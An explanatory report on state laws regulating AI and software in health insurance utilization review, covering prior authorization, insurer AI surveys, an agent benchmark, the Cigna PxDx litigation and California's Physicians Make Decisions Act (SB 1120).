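# State Laws on AI in Health Insurance Utilization Review, and What They Show About Regulating AI by Use

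## How insurers decide what care to cover, and where software comes in

Utilization review is how a health insurer checks whether care is medically necessary, and so whether the plan will cover it. American insurers do this before, during (for example, when a hospital stay runs long) and after treatment. Review before treatment is called prior authorization. The doctor must get the insurer's approval first, or the plan may not pay for the scan, operation or drug. Insurers have long used simple software for parts of this work, and more recently they have added AI. Since 2024, more than a dozen US states have passed laws on how insurers may use algorithms and AI in these decisions.

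Medical necessity is a standard set by the plan and by law, and the insurer applies it to one patient at a time. If the insurer denies, reduces or ends coverage because it decides the care does not meet that standard, it has made an adverse determination (some states say "adverse decision"). Insurers also issue administrative denials, for example because the plan excludes the service, the doctor is outside the network, or the form is missing a page. Similar disputes arise in claims review, when the insurer decides, usually after treatment, whether and how much to pay. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, almost all the state laws that apply insurers' review rules to AI focus on medical-necessity decisions and do not necessarily cover administrative denials.

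### One request, from the doctor's office to external review

A doctor may want an MRI scan of a patient's knee when the plan's criteria call for several weeks of physical therapy first. The doctor's staff look up the plan's requirements, gather the notes and send them in. Software can already do much of this work. In its report to Congress, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes), lists uses that include filling in the form, checking the request against the plan's policy and predicting the insurer's answer. In one case study that MACPAC cites, generative AI, which produces new text or images, cut the time to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from an hour or two to ten minutes.

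Some requests still reach the insurer by fax, so a tool may first have to turn the pages into data. Software then checks whether the patient belongs to the plan, whether the plan covers knee scans, whether this scan needs authorization, and whether the file is complete. It can refuse a request at this point on administrative grounds. Officials in one state told MACPAC that their Medicaid system does this, and that the doctor gets the reason and directions to resubmit. If the request passes, a tool compares it with the clinical criteria. When the file includes the therapy notes and the codes fit, approval can come almost at once. Vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds.

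Otherwise the file goes to a nurse, who compares the chart with the criteria and either approves the scan or refers the case to a higher-level reviewer. A tool can help by finding the relevant page in a long record. One insurer described using AI this way in survey answers covered by *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body.

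The request then goes to a physician employed or hired by the insurer, often called a medical director. This physician can ask for more records or hold a peer-to-peer call, in which the ordering doctor argues the case directly. The physician then approves the request in full or in part, or denies it. By this stage, software may have picked out the passages the physician sees, summarized the rest, or attached a recommendation. It can also draft the letter that goes out afterwards.

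A patient who gets a denial can appeal first to the insurer (internal appeal) and then, if privately insured, to an independent body (external review). Doctors and patients use language models to write appeal letters, and some tools estimate which denials are likely to be overturned. The independent body makes the decision in external review, so the insurer's tools affect the outcome mainly through the file the insurer hands over.

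### What the tools do

The oldest decision tools apply fixed rules. A rule might, for example, approve a given procedure code whenever it appears with a given diagnosis code. Every state and Medicaid plan that MACPAC interviewed about automation used it, most often in the form of fixed rules. These rules are easy to inspect but can still cause harm. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people. Cigna's PxDx system, which drew a class action over claim denials without physician review, also worked by matching codes.

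Statistical models use past cases to estimate a quantity, such as how many days of nursing care a patient will need after leaving hospital, or a probability, such as the chance that a request meets the standard of medical necessity. One insurer told NAIC that a model from the vendor Cohere looks for patterns linking patients' attributes to earlier requests that clinicians reviewed, calculates the probability that a new request meets the standard, and approves it if that probability clears a preset threshold. Nobody wrote the pattern down as a rule, so it is much harder to say why a particular request fell short. If clinicians denied too many requests in the past, the model will learn that pattern too.

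Language models take in free text and produce text. An insurer can use one to extract facts from doctors' notes, summarize a record or draft a letter without having it decide coverage. Insurers also combine methods. In the Cohere example, AI extracts facts from documents, and software then applies fixed rules to those facts to approve requests. A legal definition of "AI" may therefore cover only part of a process. MACPAC notes that California, Illinois and Texas included rules-based algorithms in their definitions, while Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska covered only AI.

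### Why software approves and people deny

Insurers generally say that they let software approve requests but leave denials to people. The states, plans and vendors that told MACPAC they use tools to make decisions all said that the tool either approves a request or refers it to a clinician.

One reason is that wrong approvals and wrong denials affect different people. If a tool wrongly approves the knee scan, the insurer, which chose the tool and can adjust it, pays for a scan it could have refused. Its customers eventually cover the cost through premiums, but it is spread thinly among them. A wrong denial falls on one patient, who waits or goes without the scan and has to start an appeal to get the decision corrected.

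Software also needs less information to approve a request than to deny one. To approve, it only has to find that the criteria are met. If it finds no therapy notes, the patient may have had no therapy, the notes may be at another clinic, or the patient may have a good reason to skip therapy that the criteria don't cover. Telling these apart takes someone who looks at the particular case, and some states' insurance law reserved medical-necessity denials to physicians well before anyone worried about AI. Approvals raise less trouble partly because they are the usual outcome. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that insurers approve the majority of prior authorization requests, so automating the clear ones mostly saves time.

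Software that only approves requests or refers them to staff can still influence denials, because the nurse or physician reviews requests that the software has already declined to approve. Mello and colleagues, a Stanford group, worry that an AI-written summary may give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers may press reviewers to follow the software's recommendation. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses the harder requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. They acknowledge that this would lose some of the time saved. It would also lose a benefit to patients, since a tool that can bias a reviewer against a request might also find a missing therapy note that supports it. Some insurers are trying to detect the problem instead, including one that told NAIC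 it monitors decision times for signs that staff rely too heavily on AI tools.

### How many insurers use AI

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the NAIC survey. Sixteen states sent it out in October 2024 under their power to examine insurers' conduct, with answers due in January 2025, and 93 companies responded. Of these, 78 (84%) said they were using AI or machine learning, three planned to, five were exploring it, and seven had no plans. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), gives a figure of 92% by also counting the eight companies that were planning or exploring use. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) incorrectly describes the 84% as including those companies.

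For utilization review the 84% is of little use, because it covers everything an insurer does, including marketing and fraud detection. The questions on prior authorization are more telling. Humphreys gives the number of companies that use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it for each purpose:

| Market | Companies selling in it | To approve prior authorizations | To deny them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
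| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employers | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Larger employers | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Students | 18 | 14 | 2 |

In the individual market, 29 of the 52 had an approval tool in operation, and four of the nine had a denial tool in operation. The states promised confidentiality, so what those four denial tools do is not public. The staff report also includes estimates from 84 companies of how much of their AI, across all their business, runs with no human intervention. Of those companies, 54 answered none, and most of the rest put it at 5% or less.

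I would not lean on the exact numbers.

The survey's answers conflict. It found 29 companies with approval tools running in the individual market alone, but only 18 said elsewhere in the survey that they had AI in production for prior authorization in any market. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of insurers use AI for prior authorization. That percentage matches 34 of 93 companies, which is the 18 with AI in production plus another 16 that expected to start within a year.

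The survey also has a limited reach. Its definition of AI leaves out algorithms that follow predetermined rules, including the code-matching tools that handle much of the review, but includes fairly ordinary statistical regressions. The sample leans toward large companies, mostly those with over $250 million in yearly premiums. It covers policies for which an insurer bears the risk, and so leaves out employers that pay claims themselves, as well as Medicare and Medicaid. The companies reported on themselves nearly two years ago, and they counted tools rather than decisions, so nobody can work out from their answers what share of requests or denials passes through AI.

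### AI agents doing the whole job

Most of the tools above handle one step. *χ-Bench* (CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are language models that operate software to carry out long tasks, could handle a case from start to finish. It gave them a simulator of 20 healthcare applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents on medical policy, insurance rules and procedure. The 75 tasks were divided equally among the doctor's side of prior authorization, the insurer's side of utilization review, and care management, in which nurses support patients over time. Each of 30 combinations of model and supporting software tried every task three times. An attempt succeeded only if it passed both a set of automatic checks and a review by a language model.

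The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of tasks. On the insurer's side it completed 41.3%, solving ten of the 25 cases on all three attempts, one case once, and the other fourteen never. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the top score on the doctor's side, 29.3%. Chen and colleagues then had two GPT-5.5 agents work on 23 cases together, one for the doctor and one for the insurer, and no case passed. In 18 cases the agents never completed the medical director's decision, and in the five that called for a peer-to-peer conversation, neither agent requested one.

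Invented facts accounted for under 1% of the failures. Errors of clinical reasoning made up 35.4%, and a common one was misapplying the criterion to the right evidence. In another 23.3%, the agent never took a required final step, so a failed task does not necessarily mean a wrong coverage decision. The 28% figure also does not show how accurate the narrower tools that insurers run are. Chen and colleagues had no strong human baseline for comparison, and the leading score dropped to 21.8% when a different model judged the results. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

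### Who makes the rules

State insurance regulators oversee state-regulated plans, in which an insurer bears the risk. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, which pay claims from the employer's own money. The US Department of Labor oversees these plans under ERISA, the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, and they fall largely outside state insurance law, as KFF explains. The federal Medicare agency sets the rules for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and shares oversight of Medicaid with the states.

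The state laws on utilization review are an example of use-based regulation, and lawmakers disagree about how far to rely on it. Use-based regulation applies to the purpose for which someone uses an AI system, whatever the underlying model. For example, a rule that only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary binds an insurer in the same way whether its software is a table of codes or a language model. Model-based regulation instead places duties on a model's developer, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and those duties apply however customers use the model.

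## Cigna's PxDx system and the older rule that a physician must decide

On paper, Cigna's PxDx system divided the work the way most insurers say they do, with software approving claims and doctors denying them. The dispute, which became public in 2023, was about how little the doctors did before they signed the denials. The patients who sued relied on a California rule that had no provisions on software.

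PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is used in claims review, after the patient has been treated and the doctor has sent the bill. The bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's published coverage policies list the diagnoses that make certain tests and treatments medically necessary, and the software compares the bill with that list. If the diagnosis is listed, Cigna pays the claim without anyone looking at it; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who can deny it.

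For example, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test. A mismatch occurs if a doctor tests a patient with some other condition, or if the patient has an accepted condition but the doctor enters the wrong code. The software can't distinguish these two cases because it has only the bill.

In an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that Cigna's medical directors were rejecting mismatched claims without opening the patients' files. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* draws on internal documents and accounts from former executives. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

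According to the later lawsuit, doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, so that average does not mean that a doctor glanced at each claim for about a second. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 would average 1.2 seconds per claim. At that rate, 300,000 denials over two months come to 100 hours of physicians' time, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

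### Cigna's reply

Cigna answered in a statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, that called the story "riddled with factual errors". It described PxDx as simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, that used no algorithms, AI or machine learning. According to the statement, PxDx applied to about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. It automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. Cigna said that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims, and that a doctor who got one could appeal or resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code.

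Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx would have checked about five million claims in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer of Cigna's size. The dispute is over the 6%. Cigna gave no figure of its own for how long its doctors spent on a mismatch, and it did not say that they opened the file.

Cigna also stressed that nobody went without care, since the review came after treatment. This makes a PxDx denial less serious than a refusal to authorize surgery, but some patients could still get a bill. Cigna said that doctors in its network should not charge the patient for a denied service, and that "most" individuals would face no additional cost. That leaves out patients who went to a doctor outside the network.

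The claim that PxDx is not AI is fair if AI means a system that learns from data or generates text. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, which is harder to accept because PxDx is a procedure for matching codes. In the same document, Cigna admitted using PxDx to determine whether claims for certain services were medically necessary. Under California's rule, this admission matters more than whether PxDx is called AI or an algorithm, because the rule applied to denials for lack of medical necessity, however the insurer reached them. In states whose newer laws cover only AI, those laws probably would not apply to a table of codes.

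Cigna compared its process with Medicare's. It said that when a doctor bills Medicare without an appropriate diagnosis code, the agency issues an administrative denial and offers no peer-to-peer call, whereas Cigna had a medical director look at the claim. But an insurer that returns a bill over a coding mismatch makes no finding about the patient, while a denial for lack of medical necessity is a clinical conclusion, and California law specified who could reach one.

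### What the law already required

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code is part of the Knox-Keene Act, the state's main statute on health plans. The version at issue allowed only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" involved, to deny or modify a request for authorization of care on grounds of medical necessity. The plaintiffs relied on it in their June 2024 pleading against Cigna. The state added provisions on AI to the same section later that year.

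The sentence specifies who may deny a claim, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require the physician to open the file. Cigna and its critics could therefore agree on the rule and disagree about whether Cigna had followed it. Cigna said its medical directors reviewed claims and approved or denied them, while its critics said the software made the decision and a doctor signed it.

There is a reasonable case for Cigna's reading. Clinical judgment goes into writing the coverage policy, when someone decides which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. Checking individual claims against that policy is mostly bookkeeping. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, described it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Cigna's lawyers quoted that description in its defense, according to Hilton's (2025) *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial)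 win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

But the chart may contain information that the bill leaves out, such as a second condition that the treating doctor never coded. Even a competent physician can't find it without opening the chart. The statute's requirement that the reviewer be competent in the *specific* clinical issues would have almost no effect if the reviewer never saw those issues.

Time pressure, like software, can weaken a physician's review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a Cigna medical director for nearly 15 years who worked on preapprovals and not on PxDx. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases, and Day said that in 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching errors in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared, including the wrong body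 part and the wrong disease. In one case a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, and the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which prevented an almost certain denial. This is one former employee's account, but the newborn's case shows that a physician who reads the file can catch errors that one who only signs off would miss. Measuring how often human sign-off catches such errors takes experiments, which this report discusses later.

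### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica story. Smiley soon left the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reported Cigna's response that PxDx handled only a small subset of services, that the claims in the complaint had not gone through it, and that one of the original plaintiffs was not a Cigna customer.

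By June 2024 the complaint had six plaintiffs, all covered through employer plans, and three legal claims. In the first of two claims under ERISA, the plaintiffs argued that Cigna owed them the benefits it had refused. In the second, they argued that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the obligation of whoever runs a plan to follow its terms and serve its members, because the terms promised that a medical director would decide on medical necessity. The third claim was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws, in this case section 1367.01.

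Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Drozd's ruling, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), came out on March 31, 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. So Drozd assumed the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds, and made no finding that either figure was correct. The result differed by plaintiff:

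| Plaintiff | Benefits owed (ERISA) | Fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Unfair competition (California) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dababneh, Abbas | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed as too late |
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill, Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed for lack of standing | Dismissed for lack of standing |

The claim for unpaid benefits failed for every plaintiff, for a reason that had little to do with PxDx. A plaintiff who seeks benefits under ERISA has to identify the plan term that grants them. The other plaintiffs were even less specific than Kisting-Leung, who quoted Cigna's coverage policy on the ultrasound she had received. That policy is a guideline Cigna uses to judge claims and is separate from the plan.

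Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow lost their remaining claims because the evidence indicated that PxDx had not been used on their bills. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated in a declaration that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, with the codes billed and the policy applied, and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx, but they produced no evidence to rebut the declaration. Without a PxDx denial, they lacked standing because they had no injury they could trace to the practice they were challenging.

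Patients are poorly placed to win this kind of argument because the insurer holds the records of which tool handled which claim. Even a letter that names the tool may not help much. Randall Rentsch alleged that he received a denial letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had processed his claim, but learned what that meant only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Drozd ruled that the letter was enough to start the limitations period under the Unfair Competition Law, so that claim came too late. The ERISA claim for breach of fiduciary duty went forward because its three-year limit runs from actual knowledge, which receiving the letter did not establish. A month later, in its answer to the complaint, Cigna denied having sent the letter.

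### "So long as a medical director pushes the button"

Drozd sided with the plaintiffs on the central question. Cigna argued that the plaintiffs' own complaint undermined their case, because they accused doctors of using PxDx to deny claims in batches and the plans said that doctors would decide. Drozd was willing to assume that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, which meant that the court would defer to any reading that did not conflict with their plain language. He found that Cigna's reading did conflict with it. Cigna would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", he wrote, and he held that a promise of a decision by a medical director could not mean that.

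Drozd applied the same reasoning to section 1367.01(e). If the allegations were true, the software had denied the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even have overseen it. Cigna's only defense on this point was that its medical directors did the reviewing. Drozd did not discuss the phrase "requests for authorization", which does not quite fit bills for care already given, although section 1367.01 as a whole also covers retrospective review.

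Drozd did not need to decide whether PxDx was AI, because both the plan term and the statute apply to the act of denying care as medically unnecessary. The ruling also leaves open how long a physician must spend on a review and whether reading an AI-written summary would be enough. Batch denials at about a second each are an extreme case, so a court can reject them without settling those questions.

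The state-law claim also had to survive ERISA, which preempts state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans but has a savings clause for laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the clause covered the physician rule because the rule is aimed at insurers and changes the policies they can sell. Californians cannot buy a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a clinician judges medical necessity. He added that physician review probably leads insurers to pay more claims. The order treated the plaintiffs' plans as insured. Self-insured plans raise a further preemption problem.

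On the fiduciary claim, a court could order Cigna to change how it handles claims. That relief is broader than repaying the price of a test, and it probably matters more for a tool that denies many small claims.

### Where the case stands

Hilton misleadingly described the March 2025 ruling as a partial summary judgment for Cigna. Summary judgment decides a claim on the evidence, without a trial. Drozd applied that standard only to whether three of the plaintiffs had standing, and otherwise ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate. He gave the plaintiffs leave to amend, but Cigna's May 2025 answer responded to the existing complaint.

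The parties have since been in discovery, exchanging documents and questioning each other's witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, names only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch as plaintiffs and mentions no ruling on summary judgment. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. They were coordinating this questioning with *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut, so that each witness would testify once for both cases.

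Under the schedule the parties proposed, the plaintiffs' brief asking the court to certify a class was due on October 29, 2026, and Cigna's opposition is due on January 11, 2027. The deadline for most other motions, including summary judgment, would fall in May 2027. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the suit began. ProPublica reported the 1.2-second figure from internal documents, Cigna formally denied it in its answer, and the evidence has not yet come out.

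### The regulators

A regulator can examine an insurer's files without first finding a patient with standing. Connecticut's regulator found fault with Cigna's letters the year before ProPublica's story appeared. In a settlement with the State of Connecticut (2022), a Cigna company admitted to shortcomings in its decision letters, including the language about external appeals and the reference to where readers could find the clinical criteria online. Such shortcomings make a denial harder for patients to understand and contest. The company also agreed to review the utilization review practices that had concerned the regulator.

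In 2025, California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which enforces the Knox-Keene Act, fined Cigna $500,000. The DMHC announced on October 8 that the fine was for "improperly reviewing and denying health care claims payments". *12 payers recently fined by states*, a trade-press roundup from Becker's, dates the fine to September. According to Becker's, investigators found that Cigna had broken the state's utilization review rules by denying claims as medically unnecessary without a physician applying clinical judgment to them.

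The announcement's headline and Becker's summary do not mention PxDx or AI, give the period of the denials, or identify the section of the code. They therefore don't establish that California penalized Cigna for using PxDx, or that this was the first penalty under the state's AI law. The older physician rule is the likelier basis because it forbids the conduct they describe, while the AI provisions took effect only in January 2025 and could not apply to earlier denials. PxDx is a plausible subject, since it was also used to deny claims after treatment, but a Cigna doctor could have skipped the clinical judgment without using any software.

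The amount was ordinary by the state's standards. Earlier the same year, California fined Anthem's Medicaid plan $750,000, largely for about 5,200 denial letters that gave patients the wrong information about how to appeal.

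## California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

In 2024 California's legislature kept its existing rule that only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, and it added duties for the software used in those decisions. State Senator Josh Becker wrote the bill, SB 1120. Its sponsor, the California Medical Association (CMA), which represents doctors, called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. It changes the statute governing health plans, which contains section 1367.01, the section at issue in the Cigna case. It makes matching changes to the statute governing what California law calls disability insurers, a category that includes health insurers.

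The California Legislature's enrolled *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a plan uses in utilization review based wholly or partly on medical necessity. A plan is responsible for its contractors' tools as well as its own. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but it also covers other software, so a plan cannot avoid the act by arguing that its system is too simple to be AI. Cigna's position that PxDx was neither AI nor an algorithm would not exempt the tool. The act also expressly covers review after treatment. For denials since 2025, this removes most of the doubt about whether a rule on "requests for authorization" applies to bills for care already given.

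### What an insurer must ensure about its tools

One of the eleven things the act requires an insurer to ensure is that a tool bases its determination on the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances presented by the requesting doctor, and other relevant information in the clinical record. The words "as applicable" qualify this list, so it is unclear how much of a chart a tool must use. An insurer that only matches billing codes could argue that the diagnosis on the bill is the circumstance the doctor presented. A patient could reply that the codes are no substitute for a clinical record the insurer never requested.

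The insurer must also ensure that the tool does not rely solely on a "group dataset", a term the act leaves undefined. The obvious target is a model that predicts how much care a patient needs from what similar patients needed. Members of Congress had complained to the federal Medicare agency in June 2024 that insurers' tools worked this way. But the word "solely" leaves a lot of room, because a model that uses the patient's own mobility score and other illnesses does not rely solely on group data, even though what it predicts from that score is based on other patients' data.

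Individual data does not guarantee a sound answer either. *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a hospital that trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients. One of the most accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Asthma patients in the records had died less often, but only because their high risk automatically got them more intensive treatment. A review tool with the same flaw would consider the patient's asthma, as the act requires, and make a wrong recommendation because of it. A physician who reads the file would probably notice the error, and a periodic check of the tool might also catch it.

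The tool's criteria must comply with existing law, which requires review guidelines to be consistent with clinical principles. The tool must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking". The Department of Insurance has read this phrase to include the medical necessity decision made by the insurer's own reviewer, although "provider" ordinarily means the treating doctor.

Under the act, an insurer's use of the tool may not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and the insurer must apply it "fairly and equitably", in line with federal health regulations. Indirect discrimination is the harder problem, because a tool can reproduce it from past data. The committee's example was a 2007 tool that estimated whether a woman who had had a cesarean could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it predicted a lower chance of success for Black and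 Latino patients than for white patients, and doctors performed more cesareans on Black and Latino patients as a result.

The broadest duty is that the tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. Read literally, this has no exception for reasonable care. If a tool misses a therapy note and so sends a valid request to a reviewer who wrongly refuses it, the tool has arguably caused harm indirectly. No regulator has said how far the duty goes.

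The other four duties concern oversight and records:

- The tool must be open to inspection by state regulators for audits and compliance reviews.
- The insurer must disclose how it uses and oversees the tool in its written review policies, which it must give to members of the public on request.
- The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance, use and outcomes, and revise it to maximize accuracy and reliability.
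- Patient data may serve only its "intended and stated purpose", in line with medical privacy law.

The periodic review requirement sets no interval or measure of accuracy, and it does not require the insurer to publish anything. If an insurer scores a tool by how often it agrees with the company's own reviewers, the tool will score higher for copying their mistakes. Counting denials overturned on appeal would be a more independent check. The act also does not specify whether an insurer may train a new model on records that doctors submitted to get a scan approved. That would depend on the purpose the insurer stated when it collected them.

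### "Deny, delay, or modify"

Even a tool that meets all eleven duties may not itself "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer modifies a request if, for example, the doctor asks for twenty physical therapy visits and the insurer approves ten. The older rule in section 1367.01(e) mentions only denials and modifications, so the ban on delay is new.

It is less clear what counts as a delay, but the term probably does not cover the extra wait when software refers a request to a nurse instead of approving it. If it did, the approve-or-refer arrangement that insurers say they use would be illegal in California. Elsewhere, the section treats a delay as a decision that the plan must explain to the patient in writing, and it gives plans up to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

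The old rule specified only who could decide, but the act also describes how. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, must decide "by reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history "as applicable", and the individual circumstances. This wording would make batch denials like those alleged against Cigna much harder to defend, but it doesn't specify how long a review must take or whether reading an AI-written summary is enough.

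The act is also ambiguous about approvals. It lets only a clinician make "a determination of medical necessity". Approvals are such determinations too, so read literally, the act bars software from approving anything on clinical grounds. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024), a trade-press report, described the act in these broad terms. But the clinician requirement refers back to the older rule, which covers only denials and modifications, and another part of the section lets ordinary plan staff approve requests. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024), a letter to all the plans it licenses, follows the narrower reading and asks plans to affirm that clinicians will make any "denials, delays and/or modifications", so automated approval can continue.

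The act also allows software to recommend a denial, as long as a clinician makes the decision. Mello and colleagues worried about this situation because the reviewer starts from the software's answer. The act guards against it only by requiring that the software not supplant the clinician's decision-making and that the clinician review the patient's circumstances. A regulator would have to show in a given case that the reviewer had deferred too much.

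### How the bill changed, and who wanted it

Becker introduced the bill in February 2024, and legislators amended it seven times before final passage at the end of August. The Senate passed it 37–0, and the Assembly Health Committee approved it 16–0. By June it had most of the duties above, in looser wording. The table compares the text that the Assembly privacy committee proposed on July 2 with the text that passed.

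| Subject | July 2 version | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group data | No provision | A tool may not rely solely on a group dataset |
| Discrimination | A list of forbidden grounds, including race, age, predicted disability, expected length of life and quality of life | Discrimination that violates state or federal law |
| Inspection | The tool is "open to inspection" | State departments may inspect it for audits and compliance reviews |
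| Denials | A clinician must make them | A tool may not make them, and only a clinician may determine medical necessity |
| Clinician's task | Consider the doctor's recommendation and decide on the patient's history and circumstances | Review and consider all of these |

The ban on the tool itself came late and made the law stricter, but the change on discrimination made it less strict. The July list ended with "other health conditions", which would have been hard to apply because whether a knee scan is necessary depends on the condition of the knee. When legislators dropped the list, they also removed expected length of life and quality of life. Those grounds matter when an insurer weighs expensive care for a dying or severely disabled patient, and California patients are now protected on them only where another law does so.

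The CMA argued that AI tools could widen access to care but made errors, especially when they drew on faulty, outdated or biased data. It said a physician should therefore have final approval of any review decision that AI made or assisted. Another supporter, the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, argued that medical recommendations change and that an algorithm can keep applying the old ones until someone rewrites it.

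Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They wrote that insurers had used automated tools for years, that they did not rely on them alone to make review decisions, and that health professionals already monitored the tools. If so, the ban on automated denials would have changed little for insurers. The associations' main complaint was that the bill would require the reviewer to be in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor, which they said would raise costs. They added that patients who disagreed with a reviewer could already get an independent review, and they asked legislators to remove the whole physician provision.

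The insurers failed to block the provision, but they avoided a same-specialty requirement for reviewers. Neither the July text nor the final one includes it, and both keep the existing standard of competence in the clinical issues involved. This was a significant concession by doctors, since a retired pediatrician may be competent on paper to judge a spinal operation. The California Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap Up* (2025) shows that the group tried again the next year with AB 510, which would have required a same-specialty reviewer for appeals of prior authorization denials. The bill stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

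The same document shows that the CMA's support for AI regulation has limits. In 2025 it led a health care coalition against AB 1018, a general bill that would have imposed disclosure, auditing and reporting duties on users of automated decision tools in many sectors. The CMA objected that the bill would treat every physician in California as a "deployer of AI". The bill went to the Senate's inactive file. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, which covers only insurers' reviews, gave doctors a check on the companies they bargain with and put no duties on doctors' own use of software. This helps explain why it was so much easier to pass.

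### Two regulators, two approaches

The Department of Managed Health Care administers the act for health plans, which account for 97% of enrollment in California's state-regulated commercial and public coverage. It therefore oversees coverage for far more people than the Department of Insurance, which handles disability insurers.

The DMHC's letter went out on December 20, 2024, twelve days before the act took effect, and covered 23 new laws. Plans had until March 21, 2025 to respond. Each had to explain whether it or any contractor used a tool in medical-necessity review, name the contractors, and describe what the tools did. It also had to submit its updated review policies and affirm each of the act's requirements. The letter exempts plans from describing certain tools, or opening them to inspection, if nonprofit associations run the tools and the department has already approved them.

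These filings give the DMHC a list of who uses software for what. They are weaker evidence that the software works as it should, because the letter does not require plans to submit test results, error rates or counts of denials. A plan can affirm that its tool "does not directly or indirectly cause harm" without having measured the tool's effects.

The letter is confusing about Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program. The act applies to Medi-Cal managed care plans only to the extent that the state obtains any necessary federal approvals. The letter says that the state did not yet have them, but that Medi-Cal plans "will be required" to show compliance until it does. The letter probably should have said "will not be required." A plan that followed it as written would comply before the act applied to it.

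The California Department of Insurance published *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* on May 5, 2025. The act let the departments issue guidance within a year of new federal rules, and those rules had appeared on May 6, 2024. They implement Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rules can apply to insurers that, for example, receive federal premium subsidies through the state's insurance exchange.

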